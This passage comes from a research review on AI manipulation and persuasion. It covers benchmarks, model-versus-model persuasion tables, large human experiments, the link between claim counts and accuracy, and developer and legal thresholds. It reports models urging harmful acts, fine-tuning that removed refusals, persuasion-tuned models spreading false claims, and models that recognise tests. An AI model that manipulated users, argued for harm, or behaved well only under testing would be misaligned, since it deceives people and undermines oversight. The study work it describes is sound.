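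| Actual manipulation rises | 1, 2 and 4, plus either 3 or enough people who want to manipulate | A fall in how often systems manipulate that outweighs their greater skill and use |

The first conclusion is the easiest to defend, because a model's latent capacity does not depend on its present aims or safeguards. It is also the least alarming, because knowing how to cause harm can help prevent it. Anaesthetists, for example, know better than almost anyone how to stop a person breathing, and that knowledge makes their patients safer.

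The second conclusion is about what a determined user can get out of a system that is already available. Because that user supplies the bad aim, the risk depends on whether the safeguards hold and whether the targets can protect themselves, not on what training rewarded. The risk can therefore differ between a closed mediation service and an open-weight model that anyone can modify.

The third conclusion, about what happens to people, can be false even if the first is true. A more capable model might manipulate less often because its developers stopped rewarding flattery, or because it can persuade people with good arguments alone. People might also resist it more outside the laboratory, where they have more to lose by being wrong and hear from other sources. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* separates three ways capability adds to the danger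 from AI systems that work against their developers. More capable systems may be more likely to have bad aims, people will use them more and give them more power, and they will be better at causing harm, which is the only one of the three that latent capacity covers.

These factors can have opposite effects on the number of victims, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a model attempts manipulation in 10% of its conversations and succeeds in 10% of those, so 1,000 conversations produce 10 victims. Its successor's attempts succeed twice as often, but it makes them in only 2% of conversations, so 1,000 conversations produce 4 victims. If the successor is so much more useful that people hold five times as many conversations with it, the number of victims rises to 20, although each conversation is less than half as risky as one with the original model.

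## How manipulation by AI systems is measured

The invented example of a model and its successor depended on how often each one tried to manipulate people and how often it succeeded. Researchers can estimate both rates for real models. They can check what a model writes, ask it to argue for something terrible, have it talk to another model, or have it talk to people. Only conversations with people show whether anyone's mind changed, but they are slow and expensive. Gemini 3 Pro has been through three of these four kinds of test, so their results can be compared.

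### Scoring what a model writes

The simplest benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, give a model one prompt and check its reply for manipulative features. DarkBench, by Esben Kran and colleagues (2025), tests for manipulative design patterns. According to Akbulut and colleagues, these include sycophancy, tactics for keeping the user in the conversation, and "sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text while claiming only to rephrase it. An AI mediator could do this whenever it rewords one party's complaint for the other.

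Anyone can cheaply rerun a single-reply test on every new model, but it cannot detect manipulation that builds up over a conversation. *CogManip* (2026) therefore uses whole conversations. One language model plays the user, and another judges the model being tested. The study covered 15 manipulative strategies and 13 models, and found large differences between models, strategies and situations.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) also found that manipulation rates varied widely with the wording of the prompt and the scenario. The highest rates appeared only when the prompt openly permitted manipulation, which the instructions for real products rarely do. A benchmark with a single scenario misses most of this variation, so saying that a model "manipulates 20% of the time" means little without the instructions it was given.

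Text benchmarks also cannot measure how the text affects a reader. A guilt trip might work, or it might just annoy the person. This limitation matters more for outcome harm than for process harm, because an attempt can cause process harm even if it fails.

### Willingness to argue for harmful things

*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, by Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, published by the research organisation FAR.AI. They instruct a model to persuade a simulated user of a claim, and a separate model judges whether its messages contain an attempt to persuade. The 600 claims range from "cake is better than pie" through conspiracy theories to advice to abduct people for ransom.

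The score does not measure whether the simulated user changes its mind. Kowal and colleagues argue that language models are unreliable stand-ins for human beliefs, and testing terrorist recruitment on real people would be unethical. They add that for the worst topics, even a low success rate could do serious harm, so it matters whether a model tries to persuade at all.

In August 2025, every model tested would argue for harmless claims, and many would also argue for harmful ones. GPT-4o-mini tried to convince a user to attack strangers in a crowd with a wrench. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade users in around 30% of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. GPT-4o refused between 10% and 40% of the clearly harmful topics, but almost never refused after the researchers trained it further on harmful examples. This supports the claim in premise 4 that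 people can remove safeguards, even though GPT-4o is not an open-weight model.

In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* and found that the results had changed. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models now complied with almost no requests to persuade people on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Google had earlier made Gemini 2.5 more than 50 percentage points less willing on such topics after the researchers reported the problem, but the improvement did not carry over to Gemini 3 Pro. Since newer models became more willing at one company and less willing at two others, willingness seems to depend more on what each developer does than on capability.

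However, this test measures whether a model refuses to pursue bad aims, not how it persuades people. It counts an honest argument on a contested question as a persuasion attempt. A model that always refuses to argue for kidnapping might still frighten customers into buying insurance they don't need.

### Models as listeners

Another approach is to measure how much one model can influence another. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models this way in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In one experiment, each model tried to reverse the attitude of a fixed "voter", also a model. In the other, it tried to change how a model voted.

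| Persuading model | Average opinion shift | Attitude moved in the intended direction | Vote successfully manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 3.64 | 82.2% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.21 | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 4.37 | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.25 | 95.5% | 87.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.97 | 97.1% | 83.6% |
| Grok 4 | 3.62 | 92.2% | 79.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.87 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
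| Kimi K2 | 3.96 | 89.0% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 3.37 | 95.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.69 | 82.6% | 65.3% |

The models' rankings for persuasiveness differ greatly between the two experiments. Doubao-Seed-1.8 changed attitudes least often but votes most often, and the correlation between the two rankings of success rates is about 0.1, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A developer could therefore make a model look safe or dangerous by choosing which experiment to use.

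The success rates are also suspiciously high. Gemini 3 Pro moved the model voter in the intended direction in 98.8% of conversations. When Akbulut and colleagues had the same model argue with people about public policy, about half of those who disagreed with it switched to its side, even when it was instructed to manipulate them. The comparison is rough because any movement by the model voter in the intended direction counted as success, while people had to cross the midpoint of a scale. But Liu and colleagues themselves attribute the high rates to a "compliance-obedience bias". Developers train models to go along with users, so a persuader looks more powerful when its listeners are models.

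Liu and colleagues also report a mitigation that makes the listener harder to persuade, rather than making the persuader less manipulative. They trained two Qwen models on 9,566 records of human behaviour, with added reasoning about how people resist persuasion, and then rewarded them for keeping their strongly held opinions. They report that the smaller model's average opinion shift fell by 62% and the larger one's by 49%, with no loss of general ability. (The cut calculated from the smaller model's individual results is nearer 60%.) This training could protect an AI agent that negotiates for someone. But it rewards keeping an opinion rather than telling good arguments from bad, so the agent might also become harder to persuade when it is wrong.

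### An experiment with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues ran the most thorough test on people, with nine studies covering public policy, finance and health in the UK (3,590 participants), the US (3,749) and India (2,762). In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between a more effective food supplement and one with fewer drawbacks.

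The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions. Two used the instructions described earlier: explicit steering, which named manipulative tactics, and non-explicit steering, which named none and forbade deception. In the third, participants read cards that also favoured one side. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a conversation relative to one-sided reading material, not balanced information.

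A language model then checked the replies in the policy studies for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- "othering and maligning", or blaming and running down an out-group
- sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the user
- sowing doubt about the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Two of the four outcomes concerned beliefs. People who started out neutral or on the model's side counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, and people who started on the other side counted as "flipped" if they crossed the middle. The other two outcomes were whether people committed in principle, such as by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and whether they committed money, by donating part of a bonus, staking it on the chosen investment or giving it up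 for a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were all invented, and participants learned this afterwards.

Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 327 flipped under explicit steering and 175 did not, for odds of 1.87. With the cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not, for odds of 0.54. Dividing 1.87 by 0.54 gives an odds ratio of about 3.4. A ratio of 1 would mean the conversation had no more effect than the cards. In the table, the figure for explicit steering comes first, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

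| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46\* / 1.39\* | 4.76\* / 3.53\* | 1.04 / 0.73\* |
| Belief flipped | 2.10\* / 1.83\* | 3.44\* / 3.05\* | 1.42\* / 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | 1.34\* / 1.25\* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52\* / 1.38\* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model did best in finance and worst in health, where non-explicit steering strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. This is partly because the cards strengthened the beliefs of 58% of the relevant participants in health but only 17% in finance, which gave the model a much lower baseline to beat in finance. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable when it discussed health, perhaps because of its safeguards on medical topics.

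Results from one country did not carry over well to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. In policy and health, fewer beliefs strengthened in India, yet participants there were more willing to make commitments and give up money, which a study measuring only beliefs would have missed.

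None of these outcomes shows manipulation on its own, because the model may have frightened someone into choosing the steady fund or may have explained what a fund is. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call the measure *persuasive* efficacy, and suggest that the finance results may partly reflect people learning about the task through conversation.

### More manipulation, but little more effect

At least one of the eight manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, where the model was not told to manipulate and was told not to deceive. Fear, othering and guilt were the most common cues.

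These rates depend on the accuracy of the judge, the language model that did the counting. On clear examples, the judge agreed with outside experts about 95% of the time. On a harder set, made up of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. When experts reviewed a few of the hard cases, they agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance would predict, and with lay raters no more than chance would predict. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge is closer to the experts than lay people are, but it also suggests that people disagree about what counts as manipulation in borderline cases.

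The list of cues does not include flattery or the selective use of true facts, so the mediator who kept quiet about the landlord's lost receipts could have scored zero for manipulation.

Replacing the human participants with simulated ones raised the rates to 64.5% and 22.3%. Akbulut and colleagues think this is because simulated participants behave differently in conversation. They were also free to prompt the model to be more aggressive when no real person was involved, which may explain part of the increase.

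The model used cues more than three times as often when its instructions told it to manipulate (explicit steering) as when they did not (non-explicit steering), but the outcomes usually did not differ significantly. The difference was significant in only 3 of 12 comparisons, all of them about beliefs: strengthening in finance, and both strengthening and flipping in health. The researchers counted cues only in public policy, where no outcome differed significantly. About 49% of the people who disagreed with the model flipped under explicit steering, and about 46% under non-explicit steering.

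Researchers therefore need to measure propensity and efficacy separately. Explicit steering made the model more than three times as manipulative by cue counts, but made almost no difference to the policy outcomes. A developer with only one of these measures could miss a model that constantly puts unfair pressure on people without changing their minds, or one that changes many minds with hardly any of the listed cues.

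The results still suggest that manipulative cues added a small effect, which most of the individual tests were too small to confirm. The odds ratio was higher under explicit steering in 11 of the 12 comparisons and equal in the other, although the comparisons are not independent because the same people contributed to several of them. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment could not reliably detect a difference of less than about nine percentage points in how many flipped on policy.

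Akbulut and colleagues also found that conversations containing appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the participant agreeing or acting in line with the model's goal. Conversations in which the model used othering, or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings, were more likely to end in a change of belief.

These results don't establish that fear and guilt backfire, because the researchers did not randomly assign cues to conversations. The model's replies depended on what people said, and it may have used guilt when someone was already refusing to change their mind. The refusal would then explain both the use of guilt and its lack of effect. Similarly, sowing doubt about institutions may be easiest with people who already distrust them. Akbulut and colleagues also tested many combinations without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the links could be due to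 chance. To find out what fear does, researchers would have to assign it at random, for example by telling the model to use it in half of the conversations and avoid it in the rest.

### What a test of the tradeoff would need

None of these studies tests the tradeoff directly. A direct test would use the same kind of task to measure a model's helpful and manipulative effects, then repeat this with increasingly capable models.

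The deposit dispute could serve as the task. Researchers would assign volunteers to be landlords or tenants, and privately tell each one what they want and the worst terms they should accept. One group would get an AI mediator told to find the best deal for both sides. Researchers would measure how much it helped by comparing both parties' outcomes with those in a group that had no mediator. In a second group, the mediator would secretly favour the landlord but could use only fair arguments. In a third, it would favour the landlord by any means. Its manipulative effect would be the extra money it won for the landlord in the third group compared with the second. Researchers would need the second group to separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion.

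Comparing models is also difficult because a newer model is usually more capable and has different safety training. If it manipulated less, researchers could not tell which change was responsible. They would need to compare models that differ in capability but had similar post-training. They would also need to test each model with and without its safeguards, because the version without them comes closer to showing how well the model can manipulate.

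If helpful and manipulative effects rose together in versions both with and without safeguards, that would be evidence for the tradeoff. If manipulation rose only in the versions without safeguards, the capacity to manipulate would be growing, but developers could keep it out of their products. If helpfulness rose while manipulation stayed flat even without safeguards, that would be evidence against premise 1.

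Existing studies each cover part of this. Akbulut and colleagues measured effects on people, but they tested only one model and didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision. Their closest equivalent to a helpful condition was a set of simulated conversations in which the model only had to help someone decide, and 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative cue. Liu and colleagues compared ten models, but they tested them on other models instead of people and measured only how well they changed opinions. The Attempt to Persuade Eval compares successive generations of models but doesn't measure any effect on the listener.

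Cost is one reason for the gaps. Testing five models at the scale of the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues would take about 50,000 participants. Another problem is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly tell tests from real use. This particularly threatens measures of propensity, because a model that avoids guilt trips only during tests would score very well.

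### Thresholds set by developers and the law

Some developers commit in advance to act when a model reaches a given level of ability. Google DeepMind (2025) added such a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions, enough that one could reasonably expect harm on a severe scale beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google would have to make a documented case that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

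Google still calls the level exploratory and says it may change considerably. It recommends only moderately strict security against theft of such a model, arguing that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly than some other dangers and that society can defend itself. The published definition gives no figure for a "substantial" change, so outsiders cannot tell whether an odds ratio of 4.76 for investment choices would count. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, criticises the framework more generally for relying on the company's own judgment with little outside accountability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) does include a section on independent external testing for harmful manipulation.

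The level is mainly about efficacy. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains that the framework focuses on outcome harms because it is about capabilities. A model that often tried to manipulate people but rarely succeeded would therefore not reach the level. The level is also meant for misuse, so it is a poor fit for a model that learned flattery as an unintended result of training.

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework, which plays a similar role to Google's. It said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may well prevent harm, but none of them becomes stricter as models become more persuasive, which is a serious gap if the tradeoff is real.

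Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that meet three conditions. The technique must meet the test of significant harm, appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A prosecutor would therefore need evidence of how the technique affected both people's decision-making and the decision itself, so cue counts or opinion shifts alone would not be enough.

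Experiments cannot supply all of that evidence because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, causing participants real harm would be unethical. They looked for smaller effects instead, partly because small harms to many individuals may add up to a large one for society. A regulator who wanted to act before anyone was seriously hurt would have to infer the risk of large losses, such as someone's savings, from experiments with only a few dollars of bonus at stake.

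## Why more capable models persuade better

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study that comes close to directly testing the tradeoff. The study compared how persuasive 19 models were and checked whether their claims were true, so it helps test premise 1, the claim that helpful and manipulative influence draw on the same abilities.

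The three experiments had 76,977 participants, all UK adults, counting each experiment separately. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for two to ten turns, then rated it again. The researchers used 707 politically balanced positions and told the model which one to argue for. They measured persuasion as the difference, in points, between the average final rating in this group and the average in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

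A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 3.6 points more. Other evidence on whether conversation persuades better than a single message is mixed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) favours interaction after controlling for other differences between studies, but warns that it had few studies for the number of factors it considered.

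### Size and post-training

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computing power used to pre-train it. The largest model in the study used more than 10,000 times as much as the smallest. Each tenfold increase was associated with an extra 1.59 points of persuasion. The best models of the time averaged 10.6 points.

Companies also post-train their models in different ways, which could distort this comparison. The researchers therefore gave a set of open models identical post-training, using 100,000 ordinary conversations unrelated to persuasion. Among these models, the gain per tenfold increase was slightly larger, at 1.83 points. Among models that companies had post-trained themselves, it was only 0.32 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

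Post-training seems to affect a model's persuasiveness more than its size does. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, while xAI's Grok-3, which probably took more than ten times as much computing power to pre-train, moved it by 9.1. In a direct comparison, the March version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The two versions are thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training. The researchers estimate that using a hundred times more computing power would add 3.2 points.

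None of that post-training was explicitly aimed at persuasion, so the researchers also tried two methods that were. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. The second used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one the reward model scored highest.

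Imitation added only 0.26 points on the open Llama models, which could easily be chance. Selecting replies with the reward model added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. According to the study's 2025 preprint, selection raised the smallest Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It helped commercial models much less, adding 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

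These results suggest that persuasiveness does not depend on capability alone. A company could release a larger model that persuades less than its predecessor, and someone could make a small downloaded model much more persuasive without making it better at anything else. Capping model size would therefore do little to limit persuasion.

Tests on later models support this. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested persuasion on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants in the US, in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people who took its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. In the first, a real campaign advertisement on tuition raised support by 13.5 points, compared with 20.3 for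 the average chatbot. But the advertisement lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words over seven turns.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive, but their experiments cannot really show this because the models also differ in post-training. Grok 4 was the least persuasive model in the second experiment, although xAI had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a difficult test of expert knowledge.

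### Personal information

Personalisation added little to persuasion in tests by Hackenburg and colleagues, although much of the worry about AI persuasion is that a model could adapt its arguments to each person's weaknesses. The researchers tried giving models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, training them on conversations that included these along with age, gender, party and other details, and using a reward model that took all of this into account. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

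This is reassuring about political messages aimed at voters by age or party, but less so about an AI mediator, because none of these experiments gave the model anything as useful for pressuring someone as the tenant's Friday deadline in the deposit dispute.

### The number of claims

In each conversation, the researchers gave the model one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt called only for being as persuasive as possible, and the others suggested strategies. The information prompt, which called for plenty of facts and evidence, worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Two strategies that draw on psychology did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views at length.

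To find out why information worked, Hackenburg and colleagues measured claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, with a plausible range of 0.09 to 0.99. Claim density explained 44% of the differences in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among the commercial models.

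Scientific American reports that chatbots in a companion study in *Nature* were less persuasive when they didn't support their arguments with evidence. Chen and colleagues see a difficulty with this kind of test, because forbidding a model to use facts might make it worse at conversation generally.

Their own results only partly fit this pattern. The information prompt used by Hackenburg and colleagues made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 more persuasive but almost halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. When they had a model rate each conversation for ten persuasive strategies, the use of sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people changed their minds. Urging people to take concrete action, such as calling a representative, had the strongest positive link. Without the information prompt, GPT-5 did this far more than other models, so the prompt may have replaced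 a more effective strategy.

Like the results on appeals to guilt in Akbulut and colleagues' experiment, those links do not show what changed people's minds, because a model is more likely to suggest calling a representative to someone who has already been persuaded. A rating of the evidence's prominence is also a different measure from a count of claims. Claim density still looks like the best single explanation for the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, but adding facts does not make every model more persuasive.

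Models that admitted uncertainty or mentioned drawbacks tended to persuade less, though this was one of the weaker links. If the effect is real, a developer who rewards persuasion will also discourage a habit that good advisers need.

### Less accurate as well as more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate too. This matters because persuading people by giving them more facts seems harmless, or even helpful, only if the facts are true. To measure accuracy, they had a version of GPT-4o with web search score every claim from 0 to 100, and counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. The scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate.

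| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information prompt | +2.3 (all models) | −16 (GPT-4o, March 2025) |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Selection by reward model, Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Llama models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Instruction to fabricate, largest Llama model | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

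With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Listeners therefore heard roughly 16 true claims and 10 false ones per conversation, instead of at most 8 true and 2 false.

The pattern was strongest when the researchers used the combinations of model, prompt, training and personalisation that they expected to persuade best. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. The models made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

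### Cause or by-product

Two things could explain why persuasion and inaccuracy rose together. False claims might be especially persuasive, because a model that invents evidence can invent exactly what the argument needs. Or inaccuracy might be a by-product of making more claims, because a model pushed to make 25 instead of 10 may run out of accurate ones and add others that only sound plausible.

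The last two rows of the table favour the second explanation. Telling a Llama model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive than the ordinary information prompt did. Supervised fine-tuning made the Llama models more accurate without making them less persuasive. The preprint also compares all the conditions statistically and reports that, after controlling for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive in any of the three experiments.

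However, the fabrication test is weaker than it looks. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the model must have made much the same claims as before. A model that lied often and convincingly might have had a larger effect. The statistical comparison is better evidence because it covers many more conditions, but it would also miss a few well-chosen lies among many careless errors.

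Calling the false claims a "by-product" also makes them sound more harmless than they are. The evidence suggests that a false claim persuades about as well as a true one. If GPT-4o dropped the 10 false claims from its 26 without replacing them, it would be about 3 points less persuasive, at the average of 0.3 points per claim. This estimate is rough, but accuracy might reduce persuasion unless the model could find true claims to use instead. Experiments on conspiracy beliefs have tested this more directly.

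Among the open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. This result attracted less attention, but it may be the most informative one for premise 1 because it shows that greater capability alone did not make models less truthful. The loss of accuracy came from how people trained and prompted them.

Together with the findings on claim density, this suggests that models are persuasive because they can quickly produce many relevant claims. A tutor needs that ability, as does a mediator explaining the law on deposits. It isn't specific to manipulation, which fits what Akbulut and colleagues found: telling a model to use manipulative tactics made little difference to how many people it persuaded. Premise 1 still holds, because someone who wants to mislead can use the same ability. But there is little sign that models persuade better because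 they are getting better at psychological tricks.

Accuracy scores cannot settle the matter, however, since a model that misled people using only true statements would score 100%.

### AI against expert humans

If persuasion depends on producing relevant claims quickly, AI systems should have an advantage over even very good human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), using four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK discussed one of ten policy positions by text with either a human or an AI system, without being told which. The control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all using the information prompt.

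To give the humans a fair chance, the researchers held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited about the best tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing on full pay, and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
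| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

No individual human was more persuasive than the AI systems once the researchers accounted for chance. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of human persuaders.

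Forty-three of the debaters then came back for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions, they could practise with the AI system that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's mind, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points in that experiment.

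The gap did close when the researchers made the AI write messages about as long as the coached debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. Without these limits, the AI had produced 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. With them, the estimated difference in persuasion was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

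The constraint also cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. On a 100-point scale, people rated the slower AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned from it. Their ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted almost 90% of the differences in persuasion. After Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the number of claims, humans and AIs did not clearly differ in how persuasive they were.

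The experiment changed speed and length together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. It also placed artificial limits on the humans, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and who were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. A trusted friend, or a negotiator with prepared answers, might do better.

### What listeners notice

It is unclear why more claims persuade people better, and the answer affects whether this persuasion is manipulative. Each claim might add a little evidence, as it would for a careful listener. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a person finds convincing. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. The first two explanations are compatible with fair persuasion if the claims are true and not misleadingly chosen. The third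 comes much closer to bypassing someone's reasoning, especially if the claims arrive too fast to check. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between the three explanations.

The results on false claims are more clearly worrying. After each conversation, participants said whether they felt their partner had "lied or made things up". This suspicion barely correlated with the share of claims that were inaccurate (0.05). Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This supports premise 2, that people cannot reliably tell whether a system is influencing them helpfully or manipulatively, at least when the difference is whether the facts are right. However, participants had little opportunity to look anything up, and people making a decision that affects their own money might take more care.

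Making people more suspicious in general would not solve this. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT discuss economic policy with 2,144 Americans who each held a mistaken belief about it. Some first read a short message saying the model was biased against their party. The conversations still corrected their beliefs, but by 28% less than for people who had read a neutral message. Such a warning weakens persuasion whether or not the model is right.

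### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had 2,782 people rate their opinions again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the original conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

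The surviving effect is small, but it is evidence that at least some people had changed their minds and were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The results also don't support the idea that a flood of claims works by overwhelming people. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, so if the AI had mainly been overwhelming its listeners, its effect should have faded faster than that of the humans. Instead, the AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

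For political campaigns, this decay limits what one conversation can achieve, unless it takes place shortly before a vote. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. Decay matters less when a decision is hard to undo. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI system or a professional canvasser. The AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable, but the charity already had the original donations. Similarly, a tenant who signs a poor settlement is usually bound by it, even if the mediator's arguments seem much less convincing a week later.

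### Slower and shorter replies

Since slowing the AI down removed its advantage over the best humans, developers could use the same limits as a safeguard. They would not have to decide which claims are true or which tactics are manipulative, and outsiders could easily check whether a service was complying. The limits might be particularly useful when people are most exposed to pressure, such as when a mediator presents a final offer.

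But the limits reduce helpful and harmful persuasion together. The slower AI was about as persuasive as a coached debater, so a dishonest user would still have a very capable advocate. Someone who wanted an explanation of their legal rights would get about a third as many facts per conversation. Fudenberg and Liang describe this kind of tradeoff for a designer who can only choose how much to use an AI system, and who gives up a unit of benefit for each unit of harm prevented. However, if large numbers of claims persuade people by overwhelming them, a delay that gave people time to think would remove more unfair influence than fair influence. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same claims and varying only how quickly they arrive.

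An AI mediator might separate informing from persuading better than a political chatbot could. It could give both parties a full written summary of the law to read in their own time, and keep its replies short when it argues for a particular settlement. The parties would lose little from the short replies, since human mediators can't produce long arguments within seconds either.

A limit on each message also doesn't limit how many messages a system sends or how many people it talks to at once, which is an advantage no human persuader has. A companion app that talks to someone every day could make the same 37 claims over a week. Asking a model to be brief is not enough to enforce the limit, either. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models wrote more than instructed and others less, and had to adjust the target every day to get the right average. A company that wanted a reliable limit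 would have to enforce it with ordinary software outside the model, and anyone running a downloaded model could leave that software out.

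## How far experimental persuasion carries into ordinary life

In almost every experiment described so far, researchers paid people to hold a conversation in which a model tried to persuade them. Outside the laboratory, people must choose to talk to the system about the relevant subject, and then keep talking. If they rarely do that, models could become much more persuasive without changing many more minds.

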